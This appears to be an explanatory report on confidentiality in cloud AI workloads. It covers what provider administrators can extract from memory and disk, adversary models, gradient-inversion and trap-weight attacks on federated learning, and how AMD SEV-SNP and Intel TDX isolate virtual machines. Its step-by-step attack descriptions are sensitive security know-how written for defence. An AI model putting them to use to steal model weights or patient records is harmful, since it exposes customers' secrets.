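# Trust in cloud AI workloads: what a provider's administrators can do, and when trusted execution environments shut them out

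## The parties to a cloud AI workload and what an administrator can do

In cloud computing, a customer rents computers from a provider. Organisations that work with large AI models often rent because the necessary processors are expensive and hard to keep in use. An AI workload is the task of training a model, adapting it to new data, or running it to answer requests (inference). The provider keeps administrator rights over the machines, which let it control their software, storage, network and configuration. On an ordinary cloud machine, those rights give the provider access to everything the customer's software handles, including secrets the customer holds on behalf of others.

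Chip makers and cloud companies offer confidential computing, which runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. How much protection this adds depends on who takes part in the work, what each party wants to protect, and what an administrator could do without the TEE.

### The three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes three parties that are usually involved in an inference computation. The model owner is normally the organisation that trained the model, but it may be one that further trained an existing model on its own data. The data owner supplies the inputs and receives the outputs, and the provider runs the machines.

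Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to read patient records and draft discharge summaries. A developer has a suitable model and wants to keep it secret, since anyone with a copy could sell the same service. The developer has no data centre, so the model runs on a third company's cloud. The hospital is the data owner, the developer is the model owner and the cloud company is the provider.

The cloud company may either rent out infrastructure or sell inference itself. In the first case, it supplies virtual machines (computers defined in software, several of which can share one physical machine), along with AI processors, storage and networks. The developer builds its own service on top, and the hospital may never deal with the cloud company. In the second case, the cloud company runs the developer's model and answers the hospital's requests. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's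 Azure AI services are examples. The choice determines whose software normally handles the patient records.

Real services can involve more companies than this. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI developer's confidential inference product, distinguishes the infrastructure provider, the software layer that serves the model, the supplier of the weights and the operator that combines them. One company may fill several of these roles.

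*Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating software in the cloud, assumes that the user, the model owner and the provider all distrust one another. The user will not show prompts to the other two, the model owner will not show weights to the other two, and the provider trusts neither of them. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, the provider is wary because a customer's workload may contain malicious code or try to gain higher privileges on the machine. Ordinary virtual machines partly address this risk by confining the customer, but they give the customer no comparable protection against the provider.

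### What there is to protect

The developer's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, the order and layout of the mathematical operations, can run the model anywhere. The hospital's assets are its prompts, which contain the patient records, and the outputs, which repeat much of that information. If the developer adapts the model to the hospital's past records, those records become training data and need protection too.

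Security engineers distinguish three properties of an asset. Confidentiality means nobody reads it without permission. Integrity means nobody alters it unnoticed. Availability means it is there when its users need it. An administrator who copies a patient record breaks confidentiality but leaves the service working. One who changes a dose in the record, or substitutes a cheaper model for the one the hospital is paying for, breaks integrity. One who switches the machine off breaks availability without revealing any data.

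Confidential computing aims to protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, explains that no design can guarantee availability against whoever controls the power switch. A hospital that needs the service at all hours has to protect availability by other means, such as a second cloud company and a contract with penalties for downtime.

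Some designs also leave integrity out of scope. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which presents a system for separating the data of different language-model users, assumes that users can detect significantly degraded or incorrect outputs. This assumption is optimistic for a discharge summary, where a wrong dose can look as plausible as the right one.

### Why encryption stops short of the computation

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. Someone who steals an encrypted disk or intercepts an encrypted connection gets only unreadable bytes. Data in use is harder to protect this way because the processor has to calculate with it.

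A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication. If **x** is the list of numbers that represents part of a patient record, and **W** is a table of weights, the processor computes each output number as

y<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>i2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>in</sub>x<sub>n</sub>.

An ordinary cipher makes numbers look random, and multiplying two encrypted numbers gives a result with no useful relation to the product of the originals. The processor must therefore compute on unencrypted weights and inputs, and it produces unencrypted outputs. All three are present in the machine during the calculation, even if the hospital encrypted the connection and the developer encrypted the disk.

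The exception is homomorphic encryption, a family of methods that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. In 2011, Rocha and Correia had rejected it for cloud computing in general in *Lucy in the Sky without Diamonds* because it was too slow. They also cited a result by van Dijk and Juels that cryptography alone, even homomorphic encryption, cannot enforce privacy when a service processes the data of several clients.

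### The powers of an administrator

The host is the provider's physical machine and the software that controls it. Its central program, the hypervisor, creates virtual machines and allocates memory and processor time to each one. According to Asad and colleagues, whoever controls the hypervisor in a conventional cloud can read and write any part of the host's memory. That person can also pause a virtual machine, snapshot it, move it to another server, and control the devices that appear to be attached to it.

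An administrator needs little skill to read a virtual machine's memory. Rocha and Correia acted as a rogue administrator on a test machine running Xen, a widely used hypervisor, with full rights on the management system but no password for the customer's virtual machine. A single command wrote the virtual machine's entire memory to a file, and a text search of that file found the customer's login password. The researchers knew which password to search for, whereas a real attacker would have had to sift through the file. They also found the private key of the customer's web server, without knowing it in advance, by using software that recognises the usual format of keys in memory. An attacker with that key can impersonate the server to its visitors.

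In the hospital's case, the same kind of file would hold patient records and model weights. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), which discusses how cloud companies host language models, says a rogue administrator could extract both from raw memory. AI processors also have their own memory. According to *Here is a GIFT*, a privileged administrator may try to read it through direct memory access, which lets devices exchange data without involving the main processor.

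An administrator can also copy the disk. Rocha and Correia took a snapshot of the customer's storage, opened it on the management system, copied the files and deleted the snapshot, which returned the system to its initial state. Encrypting the disk from inside the virtual machine would have kept this attack from exposing the files, but the key is normally in memory while the machine runs, and the earlier attack can find it there.

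Third, an administrator can change the software that runs. Nguyen (2014) demonstrated "template poisoning," in which an insider at a cloud company tampers with the stored software image from which customers' virtual machines start. The hospital's records would then go to a program that works as expected but also keeps copies. Checking the software beforehand does not necessarily protect the customer. In another of their attacks, Rocha and Correia let the customer verify that a well-protected server was running an approved hypervisor, then started the customer's virtual machine on a different server without that protection. The attack worked because the check, though sound, was not tied to the machine that received the data.

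An administrator who can change the conditions for decrypting a model's weights can also obtain them without breaking the encryption. Developers often store the weights encrypted and leave the key with a key management service, which decrypts only under set conditions, such as when the request comes from the approved inference program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who has taken over the developer's own administrator account at the cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, sees which key protects them, adds himself to the policy that sets the conditions, and asks the service to decrypt the weights. A provider that runs the key management service is in a similar position, since it could bypass the policy altogether.

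Staff in the data centre can also tamper with the hardware by attaching equipment to a server or removing its memory modules. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes a "malicious infrastructure operator" who controls the physical configuration of the machines as well as the hypervisor and the management software. Physical attacks require access to the machines and specialised tools. Rocha and Correia carried out all their attacks remotely, so locking the server room would not have stopped them.

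Cloud companies guard against abuse by administrators with background checks, access logs and audits. Asad and colleagues call such controls "administrative rather than cryptographic" because they restrict who uses an administrator's power without removing it. Logs reveal a theft only afterwards, which may be too late if the thief has already left the company. Some providers go further. AWS (Amazon Web Services), for example, designed its Nitro System to give its operators no access to customers' machines, put that guarantee into its service terms and had an outside firm examine the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say, however, that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. The experiments on Xen therefore show what administrator rights permit on an unprotected machine, but not how many employees of a large provider hold those rights today.

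### Who can see what

The table shows what these powers make possible in the hospital's case, on machines without a TEE. "Yes" means the party is able to read the asset, whether or not its contracts allow it.

| Asset | Hospital | Developer, renting machines | Developer, if the cloud company sells inference | Cloud company's administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records in prompts | Yes | Yes | Only if the cloud company passes them on | Yes |
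| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if the cloud company passes them on | Yes |
| Weights and architecture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital records used for training | Yes | Yes | Only if the hospital or the cloud company passes them on | Yes, if training runs on the company's machines |

The entries that depend on the cloud company can change even when the hardware stays the same. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that model developers cannot enter the accounts where Bedrock runs their models. Yet when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that one call to the service could turn on this sharing for a whole account.

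AWS has since reversed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 itself for up to 30 days, and its reviewers may read them because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive them. Customers can apply for an exemption, and some other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, have a setting that lets customers prevent AWS from retaining anything. Within six months, a revision of the terms could have changed the outside readers of a hospital's prompts from Anthropic's staff to Amazon's.

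### Trusted parties and the trusted computing base

In security engineering, a trusted party is one that could break a stated guarantee if it chose to. If the guarantee is that only the hospital can read its patient records, then the developer and the cloud company in the table's rented-machine arrangement are both trusted parties, even if the hospital has good reason to doubt them.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the processor, the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the provider's management software and the developer's own program. A flaw in any of them can expose the records, even if nobody intends harm.

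Confidential computing tries to shrink both. Cohere says customers of its confidential product need not rely on Cohere, the cloud company or the network. They must still rely on, among other things, the processor and its firmware (the low-level software built into a device), the AI processor and its firmware, Intel's service for checking the hardware's evidence, the process that builds the software, and their own computers. Cohere acknowledges that outsiders cannot inspect some of the firmware.

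Trusting a provider also means trusting more than its employees, because anyone who obtains administrator rights can use them. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes an intrusion by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. They entered an organisation's web server, obtained the credentials of an outside firm that managed the organisation's systems, and used them in April 2024 to reach vCenter, the console that controls VMware virtual machines. They kept their access until at least September 2025.

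Such a console gives its holder roughly the powers that Rocha and Correia exercised on Xen. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, notes that it can open every virtual machine's disk, regardless of the permissions set inside the machine, and that these intrusions exploited weak security arrangements rather than flaws in VMware's products. Google Cloud reports that in at least two cases the intruder cloned entire virtual machines for key systems, including stores of passwords and other secrets. The reports concern organisations' VMware systems and do not describe a break-in at a large public cloud, but the management layer has the same role in both.

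Courts can also order a company to hand over data it holds. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld orders that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to the New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Microsoft gave the FBI, under a search warrant, recovery keys that unlocked three encrypted laptops, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). Both cases involved material the companies had already stored, not the memory of a running machine, so a hospital worried about court orders has reason to look first at what its suppliers retain.

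### The argument for removing the provider from the trusted parties

The case for confidential computing is that a TEE prevents the provider, and anyone acting through the provider's rights, from reading or altering the work. The provider can still stop the work.

Hardware alone is not enough to protect the workload. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design also assumes that AMD makes sound chips and guards its keys, that the workload's own code is safe, and that whoever houses the machine does not carry out invasive attacks on it. In current clouds, the company that houses the machine usually runs the hypervisor too. The hospital would therefore still have to trust the cloud company not to tamper with the machine, even if it did not trust the company's software.

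Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The hardware keeps the host out of the workload's memory.
2. The hospital and the developer check the hardware and the code before they release any secret to it.
3. That code leaks nothing to any party.
4. Those who make the hardware, and those who vouch for it, are honest and competent.
5. Nobody tampers with the machine physically.

Therefore the provider's administrators can neither read nor alter the work.

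## Honest-but-curious, covert and malicious providers

How much the hospital needs those five premises depends on how it expects the provider to behave. Cryptographers have standard models for an honest-but-curious party, which only looks; a covert party, which cheats when it expects to get away with it; and a malicious party, which may do anything. They devised these models for protocols, agreed procedures in which several parties exchange messages to compute a result from their private inputs. The models fit a cloud provider imperfectly, because an administrator sees much more than messages.

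### Definitions

An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives for extra information. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, gives the usual definition of security against such a party. A protocol is secure if whatever the party can compute after taking part could also have been computed from its own input and output alone.

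Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare disease they have in total. One has 12 and the other has 30, and both learn from the protocol that the total is 42. The first hospital can subtract 12 from 42 to get the other's count. This does not violate the definition, because the subtraction uses only the hospital's own input and the agreed output. If the protocol's messages also revealed that four of the other hospital's patients were children, the protocol would be insecure.

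To prove security, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator. It receives only the 12 and the 42, and has to produce a fake version of the first hospital's "view": its input, the random numbers it used and the messages it received. For a calculation that involves no chance, the condition is

S(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y),

where S is the simulator, x is the first hospital's input, y is the other's, f(x, y) is the output, and ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart. If the simulator succeeds, the real messages cannot have carried anything beyond the input and output. A provider that merely runs a model for a hospital has no claim to any output, so by this standard it should learn nothing about the patient records except perhaps their length.

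Lindell calls the honest-but-curious model "a very weak adversary model". A party that departs from the procedure only by choosing its random numbers non-randomly may be able to break the protocol completely. The model suits parties that essentially trust each other and want to be sure no record of their data ends up elsewhere.

A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, explain the standard definition, which compares the real protocol with an imaginary one where everyone sends their inputs to an incorruptible outsider, who does the calculation and returns the results. The real protocol is secure if a malicious party can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one. In both, the party can lie about its own input, and it can stop the protocol after receiving its own result but before the others receive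 theirs. Protection against malicious parties therefore covers secrecy and correctness but does not ensure that the work gets finished.

Aumann and Lindell introduced a middle case, the covert party, which is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. They had in mind companies and political bodies that could not tolerate the embarrassment of exposure. The protocol itself must let honest parties detect cheating with at least a fixed probability, which the paper calls the deterrence factor, but a party that cheats undetected may still learn everything.

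The designer of a protocol can set this probability. In Aumann and Lindell's construction for two parties, one party prepares k scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one of them to check that they are correct. Someone who has spoiled a single copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, which happens with probability 1/k. A related safeguard splits each bit of the input into m random pieces. Together they give a deterrence factor of

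(1 − 1/k)(1 − 1/2<sup>m−1</sup>).

Three copies and three pieces give a factor of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. At a factor of 1/2, the protocol was slower than its honest-but-curious counterpart by only a constant multiple. The protocols then available against malicious parties were far less efficient for large calculations.

### When cheating pays

A party that weighs only money will compare the risk with the reward. Let e be the probability of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the penalty for being caught. If a detected cheat gains nothing, cheating pays when

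(1 − e)G > eL,

or equivalently when e is below G/(G + L).

Suppose a provider could make $2 million from a hospital's records and would lose $50 million in contracts if anyone found out. Cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 2/52, or about 3.8%. With a 1% chance, the expected gain is 0.99 × $2 million = $1.98 million and the expected penalty is 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million, so the provider can expect a profit. With a 10% chance, the expected gain is $1.8 million and the expected penalty is $5 million, so it can expect a loss.

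The rule changes if the cheat keeps the proceeds even when caught. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a detected cheat learns nothing, while in a weaker one the cheat still obtains the other parties' inputs. Data theft is closer to the weaker version, since discovering a copy does not bring it back. Cheating then pays when G > eL. This barely matters for the hospital's records, where the break-even point moves only to 4%. It matters much more for model weights worth $100 million to the thief, with the same $50 million penalty. A thief who keeps the weights profits even if detection is certain, whereas one who had to give them up would hold back once the chance of detection exceeded two thirds.

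Cheating must also carry a real penalty. Faust, Hazay and colleagues point out in *Financially Backed Covert Security* that in the basic covert model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone outside the protocol. Later protocols produce a certificate of misbehaviour that outsiders can check. Faust and colleagues add a deposit that the cheating party forfeits, because someone known only by a digital identity can abandon a damaged reputation and start again under another name. A large cloud company cannot do that as easily, but a hospital that suspected it of cheating would still need evidence that others would accept.

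A provider can cheat without stealing secrets. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), which deals only with the correctness of outsourced calculations, treats cloud companies as rational and argues that they are more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a customer for no reason. In the hospital's case, the provider might quietly run a cheaper model, saving a small amount on every summary.

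### What curiosity alone yields

Federated learning shows how much a party can learn without breaking any rule. It lets several participants train a model together without pooling their data. A central server sends each participant the current model. Each participant uses its own data to calculate how the weights should change to reduce the model's error, and sends back these numbers, called gradients. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round. Hospitals could adapt a model for discharge summaries this way without any patient record leaving its hospital.

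The gradients can still contain the records. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using a result from earlier research. A neuron in the first layer of a network computes y = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the neuron's list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. If d is the rate at which the model's error changes as y changes, then by the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the weights is d times x and the gradient for the bias is d. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input x.

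For example, let x = (2, −1) and d = 0.5. The participant sends a weight gradient of (1, −0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The server divides each entry of the weight gradient by 0.5 and recovers (2, −1) exactly. The bias gradient is the error signal d, so the server does not need to know d beforehand.

Participants normally average gradients over a batch of examples, which mixes the inputs. Suppose the batch also contains the input (0, 4) with an error signal of 0.25. The averaged weight gradient is then (0.5, 0.25) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.375. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives roughly (1.33, 0.67), which is neither input. But many networks use neurons that output zero whenever w·x + b is negative, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If the second input leaves the neuron at zero, the averages become (0.5, −0.25)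 and 0.25, and the division gives the first input, (2, −1).

With enough neurons, this often happens by accident. Boenisch and colleagues used batches of 100 examples and a layer of 1,000 neurons with ordinary random weights. A server that only read the gradients recovered perfect copies of about 22% of the photographs in batches from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and about 25% of the film reviews in batches from IMDB.

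Researchers have since extended such attacks to language models. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) describes how a curious server can reconstruct training text, including when participants train only a small part of the model. The attack assumes the server sees each participant's gradients separately. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) also studies a curious server, in systems where participants train only adapters, which are small modules added to a fixed model.

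Inference leaks in a similar way if only part of it is protected. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps the customer's text inside a confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine run as a TEE) and sends the heavy multiplications to ordinary AI processors. Those processors receive the numbers that pass between the model's layers. An existing attack program used such numbers to rebuild 98.6% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a set of patient notes, though the attackers had trained it on other notes from the same collection, which will have helped. To counter this, the system adds secret random numbers to the data before they leave the virtual machine, then subtracts the effect of those numbers from the result. With this masking, the same attack recovered 1.5% of the tokens.

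### What a malicious server adds

In federated learning, the server also chooses the model it sends out. Boenisch and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can use this power to extract data reliably, where leakage would otherwise be accidental. Their server replaces the random starting weights that the procedure calls for with "trap weights", built so that each neuron will usually respond to just one example in a batch.

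The server builds them by making a random half of each neuron's weights negative and giving the other half matching but slightly smaller positive values. The inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the negative half usually outweighs the positive half and the neuron outputs zero. Only an unusual example activates it, and the server can then recover that example from the gradient by division. Each neuron has its own random pattern, so different neurons tend to respond to different examples. On ImageNet, the share of active neurons that responded to only one example rose from 4.4% to 51.4%.

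The table gives the share of examples that the server recovered perfectly, again with batches of 100 and 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Server only reads gradients | Server sends trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6% | 54% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 26% | 54% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 46% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25% | 65% |

The attack with trap weights needed almost no computing power and took milliseconds. An earlier method, which starts from a guessed image and adjusts it until its gradients match, took about an hour to rebuild one small photograph.

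The attack depended on seeing gradients before the server combined them. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged over 20 batches of handwritten digits, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. Secure aggregation uses this effect. Each participant adds random numbers to its update, chosen so that they cancel when the server adds up all the updates, so the server can compute the total but none of the individual updates.

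A malicious server can also get round secure aggregation. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on language models with secure aggregation in place and ten participants, each holding 800 examples. The server sends the victim an adapter containing 2,000 rigged neurons. Each neuron responds only to a narrow band of values, so that a training example should trigger one neuron, once. The other participants receive a version whose neurons almost never respond. The total then contains, in effect, only the victim's contribution, and the server recovers the text by the same division as before. The rigged part adds the same amount to every number it touches, and the model's next step removes uniform shifts, so the model works as well as it would without the rigged part.

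Shi and colleagues report that the attack reconstructed 59% to 79% of the examples across four models and four datasets, although they list one combination at 53%. The recovered text was almost exact with a simple training method. With AdamW, which developers use more often, it kept much of the meaning but many words changed. The server also needed sample data resembling the victim's and control over the adapter's design. A participant who inspected the adapter closely might notice its unusual neurons.

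Other recent work focuses on attacks that avoid detection. *MAUI* (2025) considers a server that sees gradients only for the model's final layer and sends altered weights designed to pass an automatic anomaly check. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines an attack on integrity, in which a server with no data of its own learns enough from participants' updates to steer the trained model's answers on chosen subjects. According to the paper, a malicious server may have simpler options, such as editing the model directly or changing the prompts once the model is in use. A provider that runs the hospital's inference can do both.

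### Why an administrator exceeds the models

In all these definitions, a party's view consists of its own input, its own random numbers and the messages it receives. The federated server's view, for instance, does not include the internal state of a hospital's computer, but an administrator can look inside every machine the provider runs.

The two hospitals that are counting patients might both rent machines from the same cloud company. Even if the protocol is perfectly secure in Lindell's sense, so that neither hospital learns more than the total, the company's administrator can read the memory of both machines, including the 12, the 30 and every random number meant to hide them. The security proof is still correct, but it covers only what each hospital can learn from its own view, not what someone who holds both views can learn. Protocols that divide a secret among several servers have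 the same weakness if one company runs all the servers or the companies that run them collude.

An honest-but-curious administrator is therefore a strong opponent. Rocha and Correia could copy memory and disk without altering the customer's work, so such an administrator could obtain keys, weights and patient records. Template poisoning, the switch to an unprotected server and changes to a key's policy all need a malicious administrator. On an ordinary cloud machine, the main added threat from a malicious administrator is that they could falsify the work.

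### The argument from commercial reputation

Designers of confidential AI systems often assume that the provider is honest but curious. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a cloud company depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if any tampering came to light. They add that confidential computing already limits what either side can do, and that earlier work makes the same assumption. Following earlier work makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence of how providers behave.

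The commercial argument is a special case of the covert trade-off, with a very large L. It is most convincing as a reason to doubt that a provider would cheat as company-wide policy. If tampering with one customer has a 1% chance of being discovered, and the chances are independent, tampering with 100 customers has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> chance, or about 63%. Few large companies would accept that risk for a modest gain. The argument is weaker for an attack on a single customer, such as a hospital, because the risk of discovery is still only 1%.

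The argument is weaker against a dishonest employee, who does not bear the company's losses. Suppose someone offers an administrator $200,000 for a set of records, and the administrator values the loss of job and liberty at $1 million. The break-even chance of detection is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, regardless of how much the employer stands to lose. An employer that fears for its reputation does have a reason to watch its staff, which raises the chance of detection. Boenisch and colleagues include rogue employees among the attackers they consider. However, companies differ on whether a supplier's staff are insiders, as a dispute over Anthropic's model weights illustrates.

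An intruder with stolen administrator rights has no customers to lose if detected. Within the victim's network, the most the BRICKSTORM hackers could lose was their access. Huang and colleagues state that their system does not defend against a compromised provider, or one that returns false results or bypasses the approved software.

Legal compulsion reverses the incentives, because a provider risks a penalty for refusing a valid order. Customers may also forgive a provider more readily for obeying a court than for theft. A provider can comply without tampering, as the OpenAI and Microsoft cases show.

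Finally, the risk to a provider's reputation deters only cheating that someone can detect. As e approaches zero, the condition for cheating becomes G > 0. The trap weights for ImageNet were very hard to tell from ordinary random ones, because the positive half was reduced by only 1%. It is even harder for a customer to notice a provider reading memory, because the work itself does not change. The commercial argument therefore gives the hospital some reason to expect correct results from its provider, but little reason to expect privacy.

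### Which protections hold against which provider

The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cloud provider may be trusted, honest-but-curious or partly compromised, depending on the deployment, and that this determines whether tools such as secure aggregation or TEEs are appropriate.

Even defences against malicious parties differ in what they guarantee. In multi-party computation, several servers calculate jointly on data that none of them can read alone. Widely used protocols of this kind stop when a server cheats. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that identifies the cheating server and carries on, but doing so requires an additional party that must be honest-but-curious.

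The table's rows on federated learning, masking and joint protocols hold only if the provider cannot read the memory of the machines those methods rely on to keep secrets. If it can, the methods fail even against an honest-but-curious provider.

| Protection | Honest-but-curious provider | Covert provider | Malicious provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk and network on an ordinary cloud machine | Fails: memory is readable | Fails | Fails |
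| Logs, audits and contract penalties | Help only if they expose reading as well as tampering | Deter if detection is likely and the penalty large | Do not prevent an attack |
| Federated learning, with each update visible to the server | Fails: gradients can reveal inputs | Fails | Fails, and leaks more |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Hides individual updates but reveals their total | Holds only if participants would probably notice an altered model | Fails against Shi and colleagues' attack |
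| Huang and colleagues' masking | Held in tests against known reconstruction attacks | Not designed for this case | Not designed for this case |
| Aumann and Lindell's covert protocol | Holds | Cheating can succeed, but carries a set risk of detection | Same risk of detection, which may not deter |
| Multi-party computation built for malicious servers | Holds if at least one server is honest | Holds on the same condition | Secrecy holds on the same condition; some versions stop when a server cheats |
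| Trusted execution environment | Meant to hold, given the five premises | Meant to hold, given the five premises | Meant to hold, given the five premises, except that the provider can stop the work |

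## How trusted execution environments isolate a workload from the host

The first of the five premises is that the hardware keeps the host out of the workload's memory. Rocha and Correia's memory dump worked because an ordinary processor lets the hypervisor read anything in a virtual machine's memory. A processor that supports confidential virtual machines prevents this, though the hypervisor still manages the virtual machine and can stop it at any time.

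AMD's white paper *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020) describes the three steps that led to its current design. SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted each virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES followed in 2017 and also encrypted the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on, whenever control passed to the hypervisor. For both versions, AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might contain bugs but was not trying to attack its customers. For SEV-SNP, the current version, AMD assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may conspire with other software and devices on the machine.

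### Encrypting the memory

A computer's main memory sits on chips outside the processor. When a confidential virtual machine starts on an AMD server, the processor generates a random key for it and stores the key in registers that software cannot read directly. Circuits at the edge of the processor encrypt data going out to memory and decrypt them when they return. The data are unencrypted inside the processor, so it can calculate with them at normal speed.

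An administrator who repeated the Xen experiment on such a machine would get a file of ciphertext. Searching it for a password or a patient's name would find nothing. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so identical records stored at different addresses have different ciphertext.

The virtual machine cannot encrypt all its memory this way, because network cards and disks have to exchange data with it. So it marks each 4-kilobyte block of memory, called a page, as private or shared, and its own key protects only the private pages. Software has to encrypt anything in a shared page separately, for example with HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

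The software image that the machine starts from is also unencrypted at first, so it must not contain secrets. As the image loads, a small security processor on the AMD chip computes a cryptographic hash of the image's contents and layout. The hospital and the developer can later check that hash through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running.

### Recording who owns each page

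Encryption hides data but does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting it. Suppose a doctor corrects a dose in a patient record from 50 mg to 5 mg. A hypervisor that saved the old ciphertext could put it back at the same address, where the processor would decrypt it correctly and the model would read 50 mg. This is called a replay attack, and it doesn't require the key. The hypervisor could also write random bytes over a page, map two of the virtual machine's pages to the same physical memory, or remap an address to a different physical page.

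SEV-SNP is designed to guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. To do this, the processor keeps a Reverse Map Table with an entry for every page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner and the address in the owner's memory where the page belongs.

The processor checks this table after translating an address into a physical location. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a virtual machine, the processor blocks the write. The hypervisor can assign pages and take them back through special instructions, but it cannot edit the table directly. The 2020 design does let the hypervisor read a private page, because the read returns only ciphertext.

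Since each entry holds a single address, two of a virtual machine's pages cannot share the same physical memory. Stopping the hypervisor from swapping the page behind an address takes some cooperation from the virtual machine:

1. The hypervisor assigns physical page X to the virtual machine at address A. The processor marks the page as unvalidated, which makes it unusable for private data.
2. The virtual machine validates the page with an instruction that only it can use on its own memory.
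3. The hypervisor later assigns a different page, Y, to the same address and changes its translation so that A leads to Y. The processor marks Y as unvalidated.
4. When the virtual machine next uses address A, the processor raises an error. The machine has already validated that address, so the error is evidence of tampering, and its software can shut down.

The protection fails if the virtual machine's operating system carelessly validates the same address twice. Singh, an AMD engineer, says in a presentation on SEV-SNP that its security depends on "a combination of hardware and guest software", where the guest is the virtual machine.

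The hypervisor may also move private pages to disk when memory runs short. AMD's security processor first computes an authentication tag for each page and stores the tag where the hypervisor cannot change it. If the page comes back altered, the tag no longer matches.

### How Intel's design differs

Intel's equivalent, TDX, puts a layer of software called the TDX module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in its own processor mode and manages the separation between host and guest. Intel writes and signs the module, and the processor keeps all other software out of the module's memory. The hypervisor has to call the module to create, run or delete a confidential virtual machine. When the virtual machine pauses, the module saves the virtual machine's registers and wipes them before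 returning control to the hypervisor.

The module also controls the table that translates the virtual machine's private addresses into physical ones. AMD leaves the corresponding table with the hypervisor but checks the result of each translation. Intel's white paper on TDX explains that the module keeps a record of every page it has assigned, which prevents a page from appearing in two virtual machines or at two private addresses within one.

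The two designs also treat unauthorised access differently. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes an ownership bit attached to every 64 bytes of memory. If the host tries to read private memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. Hiding the ciphertext matters because the same data at the same address, under the same key, always produce the same ciphertext, so someone who could watch it change might learn to recognise certain values.

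Intel's processors, unlike AMD's, allow the host to overwrite a full 64-byte block. The write changes the ownership bit, and the virtual machine gets an error when it next reads the block. The host can therefore destroy the data but cannot pass off a false value as genuine.

Some Intel processors add to each block a 28-bit check value calculated with a secret key. Altered data would pass the check by chance about once in 268 million (2<sup>28</sup>) attempts, and a single failed check shuts down the virtual machine.

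### Application enclaves and whole virtual machines

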